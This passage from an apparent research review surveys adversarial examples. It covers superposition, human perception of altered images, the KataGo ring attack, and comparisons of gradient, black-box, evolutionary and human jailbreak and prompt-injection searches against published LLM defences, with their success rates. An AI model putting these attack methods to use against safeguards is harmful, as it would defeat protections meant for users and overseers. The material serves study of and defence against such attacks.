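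Gorton and Lewis ran a similar test on networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. But vulnerability dipped markedly where the features formed pairs of opposites, so it depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

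They then tested the reverse by adversarially training the networks, which made them harder to fool and also reduced the number of features stored per dimension. Interference between features was about half as strong as in ordinary networks. Elhage and colleagues had seen a weaker version of this effect, but needed attacks as large as 80% of the input to remove superposition completely.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, but this doesn't favour either explanation, because both would help explain it. Under the first, a network that ignores fragile patterns loses the information they carry about the label, and under the second, accuracy would fall if robustness requires the network to store fewer features.

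Superposition also suggests when an exploit will transfer. If two networks arrange their features at the same angles, the formula gives the same best attack for both, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement through the training data, because features that often occur together tend to end up where they interfere least. When the inputs were independent, many arrangements worked equally well, networks trained from different random starts settled on different ones, and only 5% of exploits transferred. This rose to 33% when the inputs came in linked pairs. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to appear together, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement and 98% of exploits transferred.

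### Evidence from image classifiers

These networks are tiny, and their designers chose the features. Stevinson and colleagues therefore trained vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They inserted a narrow layer of adjustable width just before the output. They checked whether the overlaps between classes in this layer predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes it wasn't aimed at. In one example, the change that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

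The correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the ten classes of CIFAR-10 were represented in two dimensions, and 0.16 with ten dimensions. For the hundred classes of a larger dataset, it was 0.61 in 20 dimensions and 0.34 in 100. Crowding can also arise without a narrow layer. Strengthening weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps the weights small, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

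The accuracy figures are harder to fit into this account. Under an attack limited to 2/255 per pixel value, the CIFAR-10 network classified 11.5% of images correctly with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. Over the same range, its accuracy on ordinary images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, and its accuracy on blurred or noisy images also rose. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability isn't just a symptom of a weak network. But the figures also suggest that overlap between the class directions isn't the main cause, because the network remained about as easy to fool when the average overlap fell by four-fifths. The main cause may instead be interference between unlabelled features in earlier layers, or predictive patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described.

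The explanation of transfer has a similar limit. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 from different random starts developed very similar overlaps (correlations of 0.80 to 0.99) because they tended to confuse the same classes. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network already trained on millions of other photographs, it made almost no mistakes, and its class directions were evenly spaced in an order that varied from run to run. These runs therefore lacked the shared arrangement that would help an exploit transfer, at least in the last layer.

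Gorton and Lewis studied superposition in the earlier layers of ResNet18, a standard ImageNet classifier. They couldn't count features per dimension, because nobody knows the full list of features in such a network, so they measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of entries in a long list of learned features. More superposition should make rebuilding harder. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which suggests those versions had less superposition.

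Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another reason for the improvement. But the activations of the adversarially trained versions may vary along fewer dimensions, which would also make them easier to rebuild. In the vision transformers, using fewer dimensions went with more interference. The experiment also can't show that superposition causes exploits in a real network, because Gorton and Lewis changed the robustness and then measured the superposition. They acknowledge that no one has a way to change superposition directly in a real network.

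Another measurement does fit the theory. An exploit that works through interference should switch on many features that don't normally go together. In the last stage of ResNet18, an ordinary image activated about 126 of the autoencoder's features, and an image altered by PGD activated about 351. The weaker single-step attack barely changed the number. An attack that worked some other way might also disturb the features, however.

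Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. An attack uses whichever route needs the smallest change, and interference between features may be that route in some networks and irrelevant in others.

### The 2026 dispute about neurons

Much of the case for superposition in real networks came from neurons that seemed to serve several unrelated functions. In 2026 several researchers argued that such neurons are less common than most of the field had believed. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

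The argument that drew the most attention came from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

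Cammarata also called superposition "the wrong explanation for InceptionV1", the classifier in which Carter and colleagues found the link between baseballs and sharks. A famous neuron in that network responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the activation threshold and on what counts as one job.

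*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, was published in November. Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* on Anthropic's alignment blog. They studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in an open Llama model promoted the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. What activates that neuron looks like a mixture of unrelated topics, but its output is the same in both cases.

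Other researchers were not persuaded. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the essay, reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to predict almost as well as they do with all their neurons. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

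Even if Cammarata is right, some overlap has to remain. ResNet18 computes scores for 1,000 labels from 512 dimensions, and Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096, so the directions for those labels or tokens can't all be perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of only about 1/64, but an attacker can combine a great many of these small overlaps.

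*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) makes the same distinction. Each block of a language model adds its result to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that later blocks read. Linsefors expects something like superposition in that stream, where compression is most needed, but not in the neurons, because interference everywhere would create too much noise. The narrow layer in Stevinson and colleagues' experiments was designed to imitate the residual stream, so their results don't depend on neurons being mixed.

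Not all exploits need superposition. A network in which each neuron represented only one feature could still confuse a baseball with a shark if one neuron responded to a visual feature they share.

Clean neurons would weaken Gorton and Lewis's layer-by-layer account, in which an attacker exploits a little interference at each layer and the errors build up. They would also make it easier to design exploits by reading the network, since a researcher could use its neurons directly instead of first training an autoencoder. But studies of neurons on ordinary inputs can't show whether exploits use interference. Cammarata's figures give most weight to strong activations, and interference can work through many weak ones, as in the seven-class example, where no input moved by more than 0.03.

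Another objection to the readout formula is that it assumes features are directions whose effects add up. Hewitt (2026) tested this assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to language models' activations. A single vector steered a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly Hewitt applied it. When Hewitt added together two vectors that each worked for their own task, the sum steered the model towards an unrelated task. The formula is reliable for the final step from activations to logits, because that step is a weighted sum by design. But it could be a poor guide to the effects of changes in the middle of a network, where many exploits may mainly act.

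## Whether people can recognise or predict these exploits

Researchers often say that people would not anticipate the exploits a search finds, but few have tested this with people. The claim combines three questions: whether a person can see what the search changed, whether a person who has the finished input can guess how the model will respond, and whether a person could have thought of the input without the search. Faint changes to pixels mainly raise the first question, while meaningful inputs that nobody would think to try raise the third.

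### Whether people notice the change

Some changes are too small for anyone to see. In a well-known example by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network classifies a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that the change is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

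People can see larger changes, but usually take them for noise. To test whether these changes influence people anyway, Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs of cats, dogs, spiders, snakes, broccoli and cabbages. They ran a gradient search against ten image networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs each picture roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, which is enough to notice but too little to make a cat look like a dog to someone with time to look.

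Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and the person then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Some photographs carried the same kind of change flipped upside down, which adds as much noise but almost never fools a network. People made more mistakes when the change was the right way up. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people did worse on the photographs with the upright change than on those with the flipped one. In another test, neither label was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered to make networks answer "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the networks' answer more often than they would have by chance.

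The effect was small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reported an experiment of the same design in which error rates were roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped changes. Without the time limit, people still mislabelled 13.5% of the altered cats and dogs, against 8.9% of the flipped ones. They acknowledged that the changes might have hidden details people needed to tell the animals apart, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the effect.

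Their main experiments avoided this problem by showing two altered copies of one photograph side by side for as long as the viewer liked. In one experiment, the search had pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The photograph itself might show something else, such as an omelette. People said which copy looked more like a cat and, in other rounds, which looked more like a truck.

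The 389 participants tended to pick the copy that the search had pushed towards the label in the question. Their choices from the same pair changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the sharper or noisier picture. When the search could change each pixel by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale, they picked the predicted copy 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network not used in the search picked it 85.3% of the time. Human vision therefore responds to the faint patterns, but far too weakly for a person to tell from one picture how a model will classify it.

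### Guessing the model's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked 1,800 people, recruited online for eight experiments, to "think like a machine". Half of the experiments used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet, an early image network, confidently labels as familiar objects. For example, it labels a golden blob a bagel. In the first experiment, 200 people chose between AlexNet's label for each pattern and a label picked at random from those it gave the other patterns. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time.

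In a harder version, people had to choose from all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of them agreed with the network at above-chance rates. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that this figure is a poor measure of how often people agreed, because a person who matched the network on just two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it. About 45% of people guessing at random would meet that standard.

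Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead. The table gives their figures for seven of the eight experiments.

| What people saw | Number of options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, with the network's label and a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same patterns, with the network's first and second choices | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same patterns, with all the labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
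| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits with some pixels altered | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface texture | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People beat chance in every row, but when choosing from 48 labels they picked the same one as the network for only about five of 48 images. None of the 335 people in the two experiments of this kind matched the network on even half of the images.

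People's agreement with the network also depended on which images they saw. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns, while a few others, such as the one AlexNet labelled a chain-link fence, looked like the object. Each pattern came from a set of five with the same label, so Dujmović and colleagues asked people which of the five looked most and least like the object. A new group agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns chosen as most like the object and below chance on those chosen as least like it, although the network was equally confident about both.

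How often people agreed with the network also depended on the wrong answers they were offered. AlexNet labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", which is easy to pick over "computer keyboard" but harder to pick over "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", the alternatives Dujmović and colleagues offered. Across ten patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were similar-looking, where chance was 25%. The second test is harsh because the researchers chose the alternatives to be tempting. But the network had picked its label from 1,000 with more than 99% confidence, and anyone predicting its answer without a shortlist would also have to choose from those 1,000 labels.

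The 48 patterns came from an evolutionary algorithm, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the network's score. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used gradient search instead, starting from random pixels and following the gradient. They showed people three of these images at a time and asked which one matched a given label. People did no better than chance overall, and they didn't do significantly better than chance on any single image.

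They also tested 20 images on which ten networks nearly always gave the same label. Even on these, a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time when the other answer choices were plausible. If the networks were relying on shared patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described, people could not use them to guess the label.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could find the gibbon in the altered panda image, or name the network's label without a list to choose from. They also found that people got better at matching the static-like patterns with practice, so some of the difficulty may come from unfamiliarity. But everyone in these experiments was shown a finished image and did not have to invent one, which is harder.

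### Whether optimised text means anything to people

Text exploits are usually visible as strings of odd words in a prompt, but it is less clear whether a reader could make sense of them. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used search to replace ordinary prompts with gibberish that makes a model behave in much the same way. They found that these "evil twins" also work on models other than the one used in the search.

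In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) looked at what such strings contain. They trained a small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens so that the strings would not contain word fragments. For a sentence about Tom playing in the grass, the search returned a string beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom". A reader might pick out a child's name and some animals, but not the original sentence.

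Melamed and colleagues then removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's predicted continuations changed. The final full stop mattered most in this string, scoring 16.2, while the next most influential token, "Bee", scored 2.8. Few readers would guess that, though the full stop also mattered most in the original sentence. Across the models they tested, one token usually had much more influence than the others, and the words in optimised prompts were rarer in the training data than those in ordinary prompts. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) likewise found that many of the tokens are filler and that the last one matters a great deal. Many of the tokens that make these strings look mysterious may therefore have little effect on the model's output.

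In other cases, the noise carries detailed information that models can use. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of short passages and added stray symbols. They then used a gradient-guided search to find versions from which two open models could reconstruct the original. They gave these garbled passages to five other models and asked questions about them in plain English.

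On passages about made-up people and things, these models answered 98% of questions correctly from the original text, 80% from the garbled text and 54% from the original words in shuffled order. On simple maths problems, the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%. The search had therefore restored information that shuffling destroyed, in a form that models not used in the search could read. One garbled problem contained "starfish", "arms" and the number 14 among fragments of code. A person might work out the subject but would probably struggle to tell what each number referred to. However, the experiments compared models with each other, not with human readers. The search was also designed to preserve meaning, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary GCG suffix has a hidden meaning.

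*BayesPrompt*, published in August 2026, argues that optimised prompts are unreadable because of what the search is asked to do. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, point out that searches such as GCG try only to make the target answer a likely. They ignore how likely anyone would be to write the prompt q. Nando Tezoh and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

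Suppose a string of gibberish gives the answer a probability of 0.9, but a language model gives the string a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. A readable question gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. With only the first term, the negative log probability of the answer, the gibberish has the lower loss (0.1 against 0.7). Adding the second term, the negative log probability of the string, gives the question the lower loss (35.2 against 92.2). There are far more possible strings of gibberish than sentences, so a search without the second term will nearly always find gibberish.

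Even with the term added, GCG still returned gibberish when it started from a random point. Nando Tezoh and colleagues got readable prompts by starting from a fluent question and repeatedly proposing small edits, which they accepted or rejected at random with odds that depended on both terms. To make a small Llama model answer "Sebastian Vettel", a racing driver, this method found the prompt "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". GCG, also starting from a fluent question, ended with a string that still contained "scoreboard" and "racing driver" among pieces of code.

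For 329 of 371 target answers, a language model judged the new method's question the most plausible of four. No people rated the questions, and plain GCG made the target answers more likely than the new method did. The targets were ordinary answers to trivia questions, so it is still unknown how many exploits have a readable version. But finding an unreadable input is not evidence that no readable one would work.

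### An attack on a Go program

The best evidence on whether people could have invented an exploit comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, released in 2019, is an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning.

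Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go AI KataGo. KataGo's weights are public, but the researchers chose not to use them. Their attacker could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, which is black-box access with scores. It started from random weights and learned by playing fixed copies of KataGo, first early versions and then stronger ones. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

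The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without lookahead. It secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo treated the scattered stones as lost and passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go, the scattered stones kept KataGo from scoring the territory around them, so the attacker won. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, then trained another attacker.

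That attacker found a deeper weakness. It builds a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or roughly six years on a single graphics processor of the time.

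### Why strong players had missed it

Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, even though the trap is not hard to see. Their Go expert judged that a human at KataGo's level would easily find the saving moves, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find them too. The attacker itself plays badly, and ranked at about the level of a novice when Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server.

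People may have missed this trap because setting it requires poor moves that leave a player far behind, and it would fail against a competent human. Years of play against people would teach a player to avoid it. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs misjudge rings of stones, which are very rare in normal games. KataGo would have had little chance to learn about them from playing itself, and its users would seldom have seen it misjudge one.

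Wang and colleagues also tried simple strategies that a person might think of, such as playing around the edge of the board or mirroring KataGo's moves. None worked well once KataGo looked ahead even slightly. That is a limited test of human invention, since nobody offered strong players a prize for beating KataGo by any means, and skilled people find exploits in language models that automated searches miss. Still, three years of heavy use is much better evidence than a researcher's impression that nobody would have thought of the exploit.

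### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the same attack without a computer's help. The Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same public server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. According to Mezha.Media, Pelrine called the strategy "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

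Wang and colleagues describe the human version in steps:

1. Set up a small group and get the program to surround it with a ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends.
4. Meanwhile, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Knowing the reason for each step made the attack easier to carry over to other programs, because a person who knows the aim can adjust when an opponent replies differently. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, partly because it kept predicting the replies KataGo would make. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used the ring against several more programs. Wang and colleagues don't give a human win rate against Leela Zero, so human players and the trained attacker can't be compared exactly.

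### Discovering an exploit and understanding it

People had failed to discover the ring attack, but they could understand it as soon as they saw it. For an exploit like this, the search only has to find one example, which a person can then explain, use on other systems and look for variations of. After the discovery, the developers of KataGo began training the system on such positions, but Wang and colleagues later retrained their attacker to beat it again.

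The same training run also produced exploits that people did not understand. Early in training, the attacker was beating an early version of KataGo, but the team's Go expert could find no consistent strategy in its wins. The ring became its main method only later, as it faced stronger versions. Perhaps the early exploits relied on quirks of one weak version, and the attacker needed a plan based on a simpler idea to beat versions that replied differently and looked further ahead. This explanation fits the games, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

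Most faint changes to images are closer to those early wins. Anyone can reuse the altered panda on the same network without knowing why it works, but that doesn't teach them how to alter a picture of a dog, which takes another search. People who looked through a collection of such images could not draw a general warning from them the way Pelrine did from the Go games.

White-box access can help explain an exploit that was found without it. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with the ring broken. Large differences first appeared in a few channels of the network's 26th layer. Training KataGo against the attack changed those channels in a similar way. The comparison narrowed down where in the network KataGo's evaluation of the ring goes wrong, but not yet why.

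## How white-box search compares with black-box search

Wang and colleagues found the ring attack on KataGo without using its weights, so an attacker doesn't always need them. How much harder the search is without them depends on what the attacker learns from each query. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, an attacker who sees only the output scores needs 150,529 queries, including one for the original image, to estimate the input gradient one value at a time. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as two queries.

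Every step of a search needs a new gradient, so the difference adds up. A 20-step search would take about three million queries without the weights, but only 20 forward and backward passes with them. Those passes use about as much compute as 60 queries, which is 50,000 times less.

### Making do with fewer queries

A searcher can make progress with a much rougher gradient. One way to estimate it is to move every value up or down at random in each query and record how the score changes. After many queries, the searcher moves each value in the direction that tended to go with higher scores.

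In the earlier linear example with 150,528 values, following the gradient shifted the score by 5.9. With only 1,000 queries, testing values one at a time finds the right direction for 1,000 of them and shifts the score by 0.04. Testing random patterns instead gets about 53% of all the directions right and shifts the score by about 0.38, which is about ten times as much as testing single values but a fifteenth of the gradient's shift. Random patterns would need about 68,000 queries to reach half the gradient's shift.

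A black-box search can also look for a coarser change. A pattern of 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged to cover the whole image, has 3,072 values to test instead of 150,528. *ZOO* (2017), an attack that uses only output scores, starts with a coarse pattern, refines it, and concentrates its queries on the more important parts of the image. Its reported success is comparable to that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, and it also works on Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier. For images, then, having the weights seems mainly to reduce the number of queries needed, since a searcher with access to the scores can find much the same kind of exploit with enough queries.

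Black-box search is harder if the model returns only a label, because a small change to the input usually doesn't change the label. The searcher has to test inputs near the point where the label changes, and even there each query shows only whether the label changed.

Black-box searchers can also avoid estimating the target's gradients. They can train an attacker that learns from experience which inputs are promising, as Wang and colleagues did for Go, or they can run a gradient search on a substitute model and try the result on the real target.

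### Four kinds of attack on twelve defences

The broadest comparison for language models comes from Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four kinds of attack:

- **Gradient search:** GCG, the token-swapping search, as its inventors published it in 2023.
- **Reinforcement learning:** A language model proposes a text, sees the target's reply and a score, and tries again, up to five times. Training then makes proposals like the high-scoring ones more likely.
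- **Evolutionary search:** A program keeps a pool of candidate texts and asks one language model to revise them and another to grade the results from 1 to 10.
- **People:** More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The grades in the evolutionary search partly replace a gradient by guiding the program toward better attempts. If the program received only a pass or fail for each attempt, it couldn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless failure, and the search would be close to random.

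The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported success rates near zero. But Nasr and colleagues chose attacks to suit each defence, and they ran the gradient search against only one, RPO, which adds a protective prompt found by gradient-based search. Reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and the gradient search 96%, so the two nearly tied in the only direct comparison. The description of gradient methods for text as "still unreliable" is therefore a general judgement rather than a result of comparing the methods on all 12 defences.

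When the evolutionary search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. A standard GCG run evaluates about 256,000 prompts. However, the evolutionary search's query count leaves out the computation that a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used to write the candidate texts.

People did better still as a group. On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the evolutionary search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. Only three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini, between 0.2% and 1.4% worked, depending on the challenge.

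The comparison gives the human crowd an advantage over the search program, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario independently, while the program had a single run of at most 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped the program considerably, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

The evolutionary search's exploits were mostly readable, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy that was new to the research literature or the internet. The search tried familiar tricks, such as switching languages or changing the format of the text. We would expect this from a language model that was trained on descriptions of earlier attacks and writes ordinary prose. Such a model is unlikely to propose anything like "zoning tapping fiennes", the trigger that Wallace and colleagues found by gradient search. The evolutionary search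 is good at finding an effective version of a known trick, but these results give little sign that it finds failures nobody would have thought to look for.

### Why gradients work better on images

The obvious reason is that the gradient's predictions are much less accurate for text, because a token can't change slightly the way a pixel can. Two other differences also matter.

For an image classifier, the loss can measure the failure directly. If the logit for "seven" rises above all the others on an image of a three, the classifier has misread the image. A chatbot's failure may be a whole reply or a series of actions, which no simple formula captures. GCG therefore usually optimizes for a substitute, such as an agreeable opening phrase. The model can produce that phrase and then refuse anyway, so a search can reach a low loss without finding an exploit.

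Black-box searchers also start with much more useful knowledge when they work on text than when they work on images. People know a lot about how wording affects a reader, and language models have learned from human writing, so a person can guess which rewordings might influence a chatbot. Nobody has comparable intuitions about which of an image's 150,528 pixel values to raise.

The results for gradient methods may also be out of date. Nasr and colleagues used the 2023 version of GCG, and the searches that AI agents designed for *Claudini* in 2026 are much stronger on several models. The best of these new searches defeated the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, one of the 12 defences, every time. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search had succeeded against the same model 96% of the time, but it had to make the model carry out an action, while the new search had to make it reply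 with a fixed word. *Claudini* didn't test the other 11 defences, so it's unclear how far the new searches have closed the gap.

### Comparisons at equal compute

A fair test of the gradient would change only how the search proposes token swaps. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) came close in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* with a method called RAILS. In its simplest form, RAILS replaces tokens at random, calculates the exact loss for each altered prompt from the model's output scores, and keeps the best one. This is roughly GCG without the gradient, a control that the experiments by Ciosek and colleagues lacked.

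The simple version and GCG were tested on Llama-2-7B with the same suffix length and 250,000 evaluations each. The simple version succeeded on 42% (±4 percentage points) of requests that the model was supposed to refuse, and GCG succeeded on 45% (±5 points), so the gradient made no clear difference.

The full version of RAILS reached 80%, mainly because it chose better among the prompts it had already tried. It kept a record of the whole search and selected 100 candidates, some with the lowest loss and others from different stages of the search. A classifier then checked the model's full replies to find which candidates had worked. This result is strong evidence that the loss is a poor measure of success. It doesn't show that random search beats gradient search, because GCG was tested without the same selection step.

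*Claudini* also tested RAILS and got a very different result. When the goal was to make the model output ten random tokens, RAILS had an average loss of 13.01 across five models, compared with 4.43 for GCG. On Llama-2-7B, its loss was 11.11, higher than the 10.4 from giving every token the same probability.

The two results may differ because the searches had different targets. Chatbots often open agreeably, so many changes to the prompt may make an agreeable opening slightly more likely. If 1% of possible swaps help, a random sample of 512 contains at least one helpful swap 99% of the time. It is much harder to make a model produce a random string of tokens, and helpful swaps may be rare. If only one in 10,000 helps, a sample of 512 contains one just 5% of the time, and a gradient that steers the search towards promising tokens is much more useful.

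This explanation is untested. Another possible explanation is that RAILS normally adds a heavy penalty until the model's first word exactly matches the target. That rule may be sensible when the target has a likely opening, but it may give the search little guidance when the target's first word is a random token.

Knowledge of how people write prompts can also replace the gradient. Another gradient-free method, PRS, starts from a long handwritten template. In results that Nurlanov and colleagues collected from earlier work, PRS succeeded 95% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 9% for GCG. When *Claudini* removed the template to compare the search algorithms alone, PRS did much worse than GCG, so its advantage probably came from the handwritten template.

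*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compared attacks by how many arithmetic operations they used. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate. Reaching the same rate took 39 trillion with a second language model rewriting the prompt after each reply, and 23 trillion with ready-made templates.

This comparison puts GCG at a disadvantage in two ways. Each attack ran for at most ten steps, whereas GCG normally takes 500, so the experiment measured only the start of a gradient search. It also counted the resources needed to use the templates but not the work people put into inventing them.

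None of these studies compares the new gradient searches from *Claudini* with learned attackers or human contestants at equal compute. It is unclear what equal compute would mean for people, because there is no agreed way to convert an hour of human work into arithmetic operations.

### From one model to another

Some exploits found on one model also work on others, so an attacker can search a model whose weights are public and use the result against one whose weights are secret. Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that many of their altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that text suffixes found on open models worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, although later researchers questioned how reliably such suffixes transfer.

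Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 language models that accept pictures and found little or no transfer of altered images between them, contrary to what these earlier results suggested. An image optimised against one model always worked on that model but failed on others, even when they shared the same vision network or language model.

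Optimising an image against eight models at once didn't make it work on any model outside the group either. The search took about as many steps as it did for one model, and the image worked on all eight. Apparently, images that exploit all eight models are easy to find, and most of them don't exploit anything the eight have in common with a ninth.

Schaeffer and colleagues did find transfer between very similar models. They started several models from identical weights, trained some on additional data, and scored attacks by how harmful and useful the replies were. An image that scored about 87.5% on the model it was made for scored 40–60% on the others, which scored about 15% without an attack. In another test, they continued training the attacked model on the same data, and the image gradually became less effective. After three passes through the data instead of one, its score had fallen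 to about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. This fits the idea that transfer depends on how similarly two models' features are arranged, since further training changes the arrangement.

They avoided claiming that wider transfer was impossible, and a later method achieved some. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised an image on one open model while randomly moving, rotating and resizing it. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and changed the loss to reward replies with the right meaning instead of exact words. On one set of requests, the attack succeeded 52% of the time on five other open models, compared with 6% without an attack. On three closed models, it succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 20% without one.

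The attack also changed the text of the request, which accounted for part of this effect. On four of the open models, the altered text succeeded 25% of the time alone and 58% of the time with the image. One of the four, LLaVA, complied 91% of the time without the image and 93% with it. The text-only test did not include closed models, so it is unclear how much the image contributed to the small effect on them.

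The restrictions on the image affected transfer to other models the most. Without them, the attack did better on the original model for one of the two sets of requests, but its success rate on other models fell to 30%, barely above the rate for the text alone. The unrestricted image had no visible structure, while the restricted one contained shapes resembling letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that many models learn to respond to such shapes because they are trained to read text in pictures.

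Nurlanov and colleagues found a similar trade-off in text. Longer suffixes worked better on the model used for the search, but shorter ones transferred better to other models. A search free to use every quirk of one model can find an exploit that depends on them.

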